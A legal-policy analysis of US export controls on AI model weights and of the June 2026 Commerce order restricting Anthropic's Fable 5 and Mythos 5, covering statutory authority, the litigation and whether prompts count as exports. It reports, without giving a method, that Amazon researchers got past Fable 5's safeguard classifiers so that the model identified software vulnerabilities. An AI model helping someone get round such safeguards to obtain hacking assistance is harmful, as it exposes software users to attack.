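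BIS may also have had a practical reason for classifying weights as technology. The classification prevented companies from treating weights as object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover.

BIS then gave up much of this advantage by exempting deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies from the favoured group, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory in San Francisco could have worked on its most advanced weights without a licence. The American AI industry employs many foreign researchers, so a stricter rule would have disrupted the laboratories that BIS wanted to keep ahead. But with this exemption, the entry did little about spies on a developer's own staff.

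The classification mattered more for people outside that exemption. A visiting foreign academic who was not an employee could have needed a licence to see the weights, and so could an Indian engineer working for an Indian company's subsidiary in California.

### The case for the control, and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the control on the grounds that a theft of weights is permanent. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model, for example, could use all of the model's abilities indefinitely. BIS also hoped that a licence requirement would slow the spread of each new generation of models, giving developers and governments time to understand the risks and prepare defences.

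The control on weights also supported the controls on chips. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips partly to stop it from training powerful models. Those restrictions would achieve less if a Chinese company could buy the weights of such a model from an American developer or have one trained for it in an American cloud.

One objection is that companies were already solving the problem the control addressed. BIS admitted that developers kept the weights of their most advanced closed models to themselves, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. A licence requirement also would not stop thieves, since they would not apply for a licence. BIS could reply that companies do not suffer all the harm from a leak and may spend too little on preventing one, and that AIA would have imposed a minimum standard. But that standard applied only to weights a company sent abroad,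 so it did nothing to improve security in a data centre in California, where a developer is likely to keep its newest model.

Industry and allied governments objected strongly to the Diffusion Rule, though mostly to its limits on chips. Nvidia called the rule misguided in January 2025. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states. The favoured group included only ten of the EU's 27 members, and left out Poland, Portugal and Austria as well as close American partners such as Israel. BIS had a fairly good answer to this complaint for weights, because few foreign companies received copies of closed frontier models anyway, and a Polish bank could still use such a model through an API. API access would not have satisfied a government that wanted to run a model on its own machines for secret work.

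The French laboratory in the earlier example had a better complaint. Because of the chips it had bought, it would have needed American permission to sell its own model, even though no American had designed the model or handled the weights. BIS wanted to prevent developers from avoiding the control by moving abroad, but such a rule also gives foreign developers a reason to buy chips outside American jurisdiction once those chips are good enough, which would reduce what the rule can control.

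Critics also argued that foreign customers would turn to China, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said of the chip limits in February 2025. This argument was weaker for weights, because the entry exempted open models and any closed model no better than the best open one. A Chinese open model would therefore have ended the control on American models of equal quality. An American developer would have lost a sale only if its model was clearly better than the open ones and the customer refused to use it on the developer's servers.

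BIS issued the rule without first publishing a draft for comment, which ECRA allows. It gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and invited comments until the same date. It received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### Did 10^26 identify the right models?

BIS chose to count operations because it regarded them as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Developers set a computing budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will be covered. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at about the same number, which is not true of most measures of what a model can do. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already on servers around the world, and BIS thought controlling them would be futile. It expected the next generation of models, above that threshold, to make activities that threatened national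 security significantly easier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same figure to decide which developers must report to the government.

By the end of 2026, the threshold of 10^26 operations no longer worked well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

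Unless BIS's rule on synthetic data raised the totals, 4E091 would not have covered those models even if BIS had enforced it, so Anthropic would not have needed a licence under the entry to send their weights to a company in Brazil. A statement about most models may not hold for a particular one, and Kaplan may not have counted operations the way BIS required. Even so, a control meant to cover the most advanced American models would have missed several of them within two years.

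Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, while the threshold in 4E091 could only stay the same or rise. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same level, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 could be matched in January 2027 by one that took about 1.1 × 10^25, well below the threshold. BIS would have had to lower the threshold regularly to keep controlling equally capable models. Each cut would also have covered older models that had used a lot of computation inefficiently, although the exemption for models no better than the best open one would have excluded many of these.

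Kaplan also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used. BIS would therefore have struggled to tell from public information which models exceeded the threshold, and would have relied on the developers' own records.

BIS could instead base the licence requirement on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can reliably write working exploits or help non-experts make a biological agent. These tests measure danger more directly than a computing threshold does, but the developer learns the results only after training the model, and testers may miss an ability if they do not look hard enough. A model can also improve after release as people find better ways to use it. BIS could combine the two methods by using a fairly low computing threshold to decide which models need testing, and the tests to decide which weights need a licence. In 2025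 it promised to consider other measures as they became available, but it withdrew the entry before adopting any.

### Removal, and the status of closed weights today

On May 12 or 13, 2025 (accounts differ), shortly before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the rescission on its regulatory agenda that year but took 18 months to carry it out.

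During that time 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency does not repeal a rule by announcing that it will not enforce it, so a company that exported covered weights without a licence was technically breaking the law. If the government had later tried to punish the company, the company would have objected that the government had said it would not enforce the rule. The entry was still on the list in June 2026, when Commerce sent its order about two Anthropic models.

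The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that also imposed new controls on remote use of advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on November 19. Gayed's article for investors, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), gives the citation. In the new rule, BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule and rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and the Diffusion Rule's other changes.

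The table compares what 4E091 would have required for weights above the threshold with the legal position since the repeal. The comparison holds only if no other list entry, end-use control, sanction or special order applies.

| Transaction | Under 4E091, if BIS had enforced it | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer copies its weights to its own data centre in Ireland | No licence if the site met the AIA security conditions | No licence |
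| The developer sells a copy to a Polish bank | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence |
| A French laboratory that trained its model in France on chips subject to the EAR sells a copy to a Brazilian bank | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Generally outside the EAR |
| A permanent foreign employee of an American developer handles the weights in California | No licence | No licence |
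| A user in Shanghai sends prompts to a model in Virginia | No licence | No licence under any list entry |

Closed weights in the United States are therefore either EAR99 or, if they are neither software nor technology, not an item at all. A model fine-tuned for hacking may be an exception, because the intrusion-software entries might cover it. If weights are EAR99, an American developer still needs a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List, to a heavily sanctioned country or to a military-intelligence user in China. The developer ordinarily would not need one to send its most advanced weights to an unlisted private company in Shanghai. No leading developer has an obvious reason to do that, but preventing it would depend on the developer's own caution and on BIS quickly issuing an is-informed letter.

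Since 4E091 was removed, no provision of the EAR states that weights are technology. The government can cite the entry as evidence of how BIS understood its own terms, but a company can answer that BIS deleted it and never explained the classification. BIS could settle the question by creating a new entry, and ECRA would again let it do so without first asking for comments. BIS would have to define the covered models differently, because the 2025 threshold would miss many of the models it is most likely to worry about.

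## The June 2026 order against access to two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to obtain a licence before supplying either of two of its AI models to any foreign person in any country. Commerce did not use the control list, where ECCN 4E091 still appeared but was not enforced. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. The letter cited two legal provisions, but it is doubtful that either supports such a broad requirement.

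### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company meant Fable 5 for general use and gave it strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

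Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several tense calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, according to Politico reporting cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

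Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

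On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes passages that lifted the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and he left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The main sentence of the June 12 letter referred only to exporting and transferring the models, but the second letter's reference to access suggests that Commerce also meant to cover people who only used them on Anthropic's servers.

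Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had first agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

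| Person using or working on a model | June 12 to 25 | June 26 to 29 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign user of Fable 5, in any country | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Foreign employee of a listed partner, using Mythos 5 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic, working on Mythos 5 | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic, working on Fable 5 | Licence | Licence | No licence |
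| American in the United States, using Fable 5 | No licence, but the model was off | No licence, but the model was off | No licence |

### Checking users' nationality

The letter did not require a licence for Americans in the United States. They lost access because, Anthropic said, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An IP address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship.

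Anthropic needed to know each user's location and citizenship. A French student in Boston was a foreign person, and an American in Paris was at a foreign destination, so the company could serve neither without a licence. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have excluded the American but not the student. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every "foreign national". The letter's term, "foreign person", is slightly narrower because it excludes green-card holders, which gave the company another status to check.

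Business customers were a harder problem. A company that builds a product on Anthropic's API sends prompts on behalf of its own staff and customers, whom Anthropic never deals with. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. Few companies had any reason to build such controls before, because BIS had told a cloud provider in 2009 that it did not need to ask about its users' nationality.

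The letter took effect at once, so Anthropic had no time to screen users. Given several weeks, it could perhaps have reopened Fable 5 to people who sent in a passport and agreed to use the model only in the United States, though many customers would have refused and some would have lied. The shutdown also cut off users in allied countries, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

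### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, gave the administration's side on X, writing that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the control "reluctantly" because he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

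Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. When it later tested other models, three less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to everyone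 would halt nearly all new releases.

Anthropic's comparison is the most specific public evidence on either side, although the company ran the tests itself. If an attacker can get the same help from a weaker model, removing Fable 5 does little to stop him. But the comparison covers only what Amazon found. Officials may have been more worried about the next bypass, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. Through Fable 5, the public had access to the same underlying model with filters, and someone had just shown that the filters could fail.

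That would have been a reasonable concern, but it applies to any strong model that relies on filters. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Within two weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. This shows that a fix was possible, but not what Amodei said on June 12.

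Some observers suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports this suspicion and the opposite view of Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect the government to believe it.

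### What process does section 4817 require?

The letter relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" and works in two stages.

Under subsection (a), the President leads a regular process in which several departments identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not cover. The departments must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would slow its spread. The process must include a public notice and comment period.

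Under subsection (b), Commerce controls the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore approved the use of is-informed letters to control an emerging technology. It remains uncertain whether anyone had identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or models like them, under subsection (a).

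The statute's wording suggests that "interim" refers to the time between identifying a technology and publishing a full regulation. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), published by the law firm Akin Gump when the section was new, read it this way, describing an "interagency, regular order process" for identifying technologies and then controlling them. The government could still argue that an interim control is useful only if Commerce can impose it quickly, before a process with public comments is finished.

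A better argument for the government is that the public has already had a chance to comment. In November 2018 Commerce asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. But that notice listed broad fields and asked which parts of them deserved control. It did not identify any technology, and models with these abilities did not yet exist.

Section 4817 also requires Commerce to consider restricted countries and likely end uses and users when it sets the level of control. A requirement that applies equally to Canada and Russia is hard to reconcile with that instruction, though Commerce could reply that a hacking tool is dangerous no matter who has it.

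Section 4817 also provides that Commerce "may not control under this subsection" any technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title. Section 1702(b) contains the Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials from sanctions. ECRA has no equivalent protection that applies to the whole act. If a court decided that a model or its replies were informational materials, Commerce could not use section 4817 against them and would have to rely on its other powers under ECRA.

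### Can section 744.22 support a worldwide requirement?

The letter's other authority, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, requires no interagency process or public notice. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the agency to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)" of any item subject to the EAR, but only because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or user of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or one of the most heavily sanctioned states.

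The definition of a military-intelligence *use* is narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing military items that support a military-intelligence organisation. Ordinary spying with a chatbot would not qualify, although building a hacking tool that counts as a weapon might. The government would do better to rely on the definition of a military-intelligence *user*, which covers bodies such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS can act on the risk that an item will reach one of these bodies, wherever that body is located.

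That gives the government a serious argument for going beyond the named countries. A GRU officer can open an account through a server in Paris or buy one from a reseller, and Anthropic could not tell him from an ordinary user in Paris. So every unverified foreign account carried some risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that BIS had a factual basis in the public record for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use these models.

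The argument does not work for people Anthropic had already identified, such as its own foreign employees and its Mythos 5 partners. Commerce effectively conceded this two weeks later when it exempted the employees and chosen partners for that model. The word "specific" also weakens the government's position, because a requirement covering every foreign person hardly identifies particular exports.

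The rest of section 744.22 suggests that it was written for suspicious transactions. An applicant must give BIS all known information about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. An applicant who wanted to give a Canadian programmer access to Fable 5 would have had no such use or user to report, but would still have faced the presumption. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Section 744.22 could probably support a letter about users in China and Russia, known resellers and perhaps customers who refuse to identify themselves, but it offers little support for the letter that Lutnick sent.

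Both provisions also leave the government with the problem of showing that a user who only sends prompts has received an export at all.

### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contains twelve questions and asks for answers by June 26. They wanted to know:

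- which legal powers Commerce relied on, and whether it had followed the interagency and public process in section 4817
- what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, and who had carried out the technical tests
- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard
- whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first
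- what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement, and who would decide
- whether other developers would receive similar letters.

The members cited the wrong provision for the public process, but the error does not weaken their question. Section 4817(b)(2)(B), which they cited, lists the countries and end uses that Commerce must consider. The comment period is in subsection (a).

Kessler answered part of it in July, at a budget hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to tell a company that it needs a licence. That seems correct for section 744.22(b), because the regulation gives the power to BIS alone. It does not fully answer the question for section 4817, which requires other departments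 to help identify the technology before Commerce can control it. If they had already done so, Kessler could have said when, but he did not.

Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

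### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue. On June 23, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, filed a lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington. Legion had built its drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind its competitors cannot catch up.

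Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block during the case. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, IEEPA (the sanctions statute) and the Administrative Procedure Act (the general law on agency decisions), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The complaint also invokes the Berman Amendment and the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers the major questions argument the most consequential, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs.

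The Berman argument has some use even though Commerce did not rely on IEEPA, because section 4817 incorporates the same exemption. The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act is weaker, since Congress exempted most of Commerce's work under ECRA from that statute. Legion can still ask a judge to stop officials from acting wholly outside their powers, but such claims rarely succeed. For its major questions argument, Legion can point to a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government can answer that Congress deliberately gave Commerce broad powers over exports, and that this order concerned two models from one company.

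Legion would also have to show that the government caused its losses. The order plainly required a licence for Legion's Canadian programmers. Legion's American staff lost access because of how Anthropic complied, although Anthropic had little real choice.

The withdrawal on June 30 probably hurt the suit more than any of these points, since a court has no order left to cancel. Judges sometimes let a case continue when the government has stopped the disputed conduct but remains free to resume it, and Lutnick's statement that he could reimpose the controls would help Legion make that argument. Rasser was still treating the suit as an active challenge on July 23, and news outlets have not reported a ruling or a dismissal since.

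### Foreign employees who handle weights

The order fits existing export law best as applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, the case that attracted the least public attention. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Some engineers in San Francisco can open, copy and change the weight files, so if weights count as technology, letting a foreign engineer inspect them is probably a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay reaches the same conclusion about employees who work directly with weights.

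A foreign lawyer or salesperson at Anthropic who uses Fable 5 to draft an email receives only text, as a customer does. The company could have complied with a control on weights by limiting who can reach certain files, without checking millions of customers, because an employer already knows which of its staff are on work visas. The government would still have had to show that weights are technology and not closer to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes.

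The order was stricter on foreign staff than 4E091, the rule it bypassed. 4E091 would have let permanent foreign employees of an American developer work on its weights without a licence. Under the June 12 letter, a British engineer and a Chinese engineer in the same office both needed one. An ordinary deemed-export control distinguishes between countries, and often would not have required a licence for the British engineer.

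Rozenshtein warned that the restriction might also shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards, and that in the long run such controls would make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad. For four days after the second letter, Anthropic's foreign engineers needed a licence to work on Fable 5 but not on Mythos 5, although Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. The distinction made no sense as a control on weights, but Commerce may have been dealing with one model at a time.

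### A published listing instead of a letter

Commerce could have written one rule covering every developer, using the temporary 0Y521 series that Mayer Brown suggests. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. BIS used the series in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images, requiring a licence to export it to any country except Canada.

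A listing would have answered several of the congressmen's questions. Anthropic's competitors would have known whether their own models were covered, and developers could have checked a model against the published description before releasing it. BIS would also have found it harder to single out one company, because any model that met the description would need the same licence. BIS can publish a listing without first asking for comments, so the process need not be slow once it has settled on the wording.

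The difficult part is wording the entry, because the government's concern in June was safeguards that someone had bypassed, and a list entry normally describes an item itself rather than how well its maker guards it. BIS could describe a model by its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Such an entry would cover both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, since they share an underlying model, and BIS would then need a licence exception for models with good enough safeguards. Listing the model as technology (0E521) rather than software (0D521) would also require licences for many foreign staff unless BIS exempted them, as it did in 4E091.

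A listing would not have made answering a prompt an export, so it alone might have controlled the weights but not use of the chatbot. BIS has not tried a listing for AI models.

### The voluntary review and its enforcement

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show such models to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with the government on which trusted partners would get early access.

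The executive order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. This disclaimer does not make the June 12 letter unlawful, because Commerce's export powers come from Congress and the executive order did not take them away. But the letter makes it less convincing to call the order's process "voluntary". When Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process.

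Developers had already begun to cooperate more closely with the government. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". When Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Commerce could have made similar commitments a condition of a licence, but it obtained these without granting one, and they covered models that did not yet exist.

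The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework exempts cheaper open models. BIS likewise has little power under export law over weights that anyone can download. But a developer that wants to avoid the review might then prefer to release its weights, which no one can recall if testers later find a dangerous ability.

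The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether a developer in the programme could also share a model with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

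## Whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export

The June 2026 letter could restrict Anthropic's dealings with its customers only if serving a customer was an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Commerce used existing EAR terms to describe what needed a licence. According to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security, the order covered sending or taking the two models out of the United States, sending them from one foreign country to another, retransferring them within a foreign country, and releasing them. The term that might fit a prompt depends on where the user and the server are.

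| Term | What has to happen under the EAR | Customer it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sending or taking the model out of the United States | The model leaves the country | A user in Paris, served from Virginia |
| Sending it between foreign countries | The model crosses a border abroad | A user in Paris, served from Ireland |
| Retransferring it within a foreign country | The model gets a new end use or end user | A user in Dublin, served from Ireland |
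| Releasing it to a foreign person | The person learns technology or source code | A French student in Boston, served from Virginia |

### Users abroad: did the model leave the country?

Suppose a user in Paris sends a prompt to a company's model in Virginia. Under the general definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) regulations, the company exports the model only if there is an "actual shipment or transmission" of it out of the United States, "in any manner". The reply goes to Paris, but the weights stay in Virginia, so the company has not exported the model under this definition. BIS reached the same result for hosted software in its 2014 advisory opinion.

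BIS still defines "export" more broadly for encryption software, which a company exports by making it "available for transfer outside the United States" over a network without adequate precautions. BIS would hardly have needed this special rule if making software available to foreigners were already an export. Even the special rule concerns people who obtain a copy, for example by downloading it, and does not mention people who use a program on someone else's server.

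A company that hosts a model can also argue that it provides a service. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security told two commenters that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from Americans' work on certain weapons and the servicing of items involved in a violation. But calling something a service does not exempt any items that come with it.

Commerce has a better argument when the server is abroad. If weights are an item, copying them to a data centre in Ireland is an ordinary export, so the letter required a licence for any new copy. Once the weights are there, a change in their end use or end user within Ireland is an in-country transfer. BIS takes such changes seriously because a licence for one use does not cover others.

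If an American company installed a model in Ireland for its own research and later opened it to the Irish public, Commerce could reasonably say that the end use had changed. It would have a harder time arguing that every new customer in Dublin becomes an end user of the weights, since a hospital's patients do not become end users of its scanner. The argument would also not cover a customer in Paris, because the definition concerns changes within a single country.

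### Foreign users in the United States: did they receive technology?

When the French student in Boston sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, nothing leaves the country. The Commerce Department therefore has to rely on the deemed export rule and show that Anthropic released technology or source code to her.

Section 734.15 describes two kinds of release. One is a "visual or other inspection" by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code subject to the EAR. The other is an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad.

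The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this wording in 2016. The older definition had covered foreigners' visual inspection of American equipment and facilities. BIS dropped that provision because "merely seeing an item briefly" may not be enough to reveal the technology behind it. BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release, because such access does not reveal them. Three commenters worried that the text did not make this explicit enough, but BIS thought its intent was clear.

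The State Department took the same position that year for technical data about arms. According to the law firm Steptoe, this was a notable change because the department had long treated a foreign person's theoretical access to such data as an export. Under the new interpretation, a release occurs only if the foreign person "does actually access technical data".

BIS excluded potential access because it does not reveal technology, and using a chatbot ordinarily does not reveal the model's technology either. Commerce could answer that the student actually uses the model, but that reasoning would still apply to her. She sees only the model's output, which can show her that the model can translate a contract or find a bug, but not the values of its weights, how its developers arranged them or how they trained it.

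In unusual cases, a reply could reveal technology about the model. For instance, if the developer had left confidential engineering notes in the training data and the model repeated them, the developer would have released the notes. That would be a reason to keep such material out of the model, but not to treat every conversation as a release of the whole model.

The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States. The exception is Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom work directly with the weights. Even for employees, a deemed-export requirement on a new technology was unusual. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from such requirements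 because it worried about the effect on American business.

### The government's argument from capability

A stronger defense of the order starts with what a foreign user can do with the model. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out this defense in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls, the argument goes, have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If officials believe that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious response is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

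Andrew Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, rather than possession of a technology, and that the government's theory treats such access like the sharing of controlled technical knowledge. This theory is hard to dismiss because a Russian intelligence officer who can query a model all day gets much of the benefit of owning it. If the aim is to keep that benefit from him, a rule that covers only the weights misses much of the danger.

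The EAR control items, and a capability is not an item. If a foreign company orders parts from an American machine shop that owns a controlled machine tool, the customer benefits from the tool's precision, but the shop exports only the parts. Whether the parts need a licence depends on what they are. By the same reasoning, BIS can control a model's replies if they contain controlled technology, but sending a reply does not export the model.

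The comparison with a machine shop understates the risk. A shop makes a limited number of parts and its staff can read the drawings, while a model can answer thousands of people at once before anyone at the company has seen their requests. This difference is a good reason to write a rule on access, but it does not show that the existing rule already covers access.

The government could also rely on ECRA, which defines "export" more loosely than the EAR do. The letter cited section 4817 of ECRA as well as the EAR, so Commerce could claim to be applying the broader statutory definition directly. The Harvard essay somewhat supports this argument by noting that Congress appears to have ratified BIS's power to count deemed exports as exports. If BIS could extend the word to events inside the United States, it might be able to extend it again.

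But Congress accepted a definition limited to releases of technology or source code. When it passed ECRA in 2018, BIS had already said publicly that potential access was not a release, and had told cloud companies that their customers' remote use of software was not an export. Congress could have rejected those positions but did not. Commerce also used the EAR's terms in its letter, so a court would probably give those terms their EAR meanings.

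### Could an API key count as an export?

A rule from December 2024 gives the government an argument closer to the text of the regulations. Under section 734.19(b), BIS controls "software keys", also called software license keys, in the same way as the software they let people use, so a company that needs a licence to export a program also needs one to export its key.

Anthropic gives each API customer a key, a string of characters that identifies the account and lets the customer's programs query the model. The June 12 letter required a licence to export Fable 5. If Fable 5 is software and an API key is a software key, sending a key to a customer in Paris needed a licence too. This argument doesn't require the model to leave Virginia, because the key itself goes to Paris.

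The rest of the paragraph suggests that BIS was thinking of a customer who already has the program and needs a key to start using it or to renew a licence. The rule refers to the "initial export" of the software "and the associated software key", but a company that hosts a model makes no initial export to the customer. Reading the rule to cover accounts on a server would also contradict the 2014 advisory opinion.

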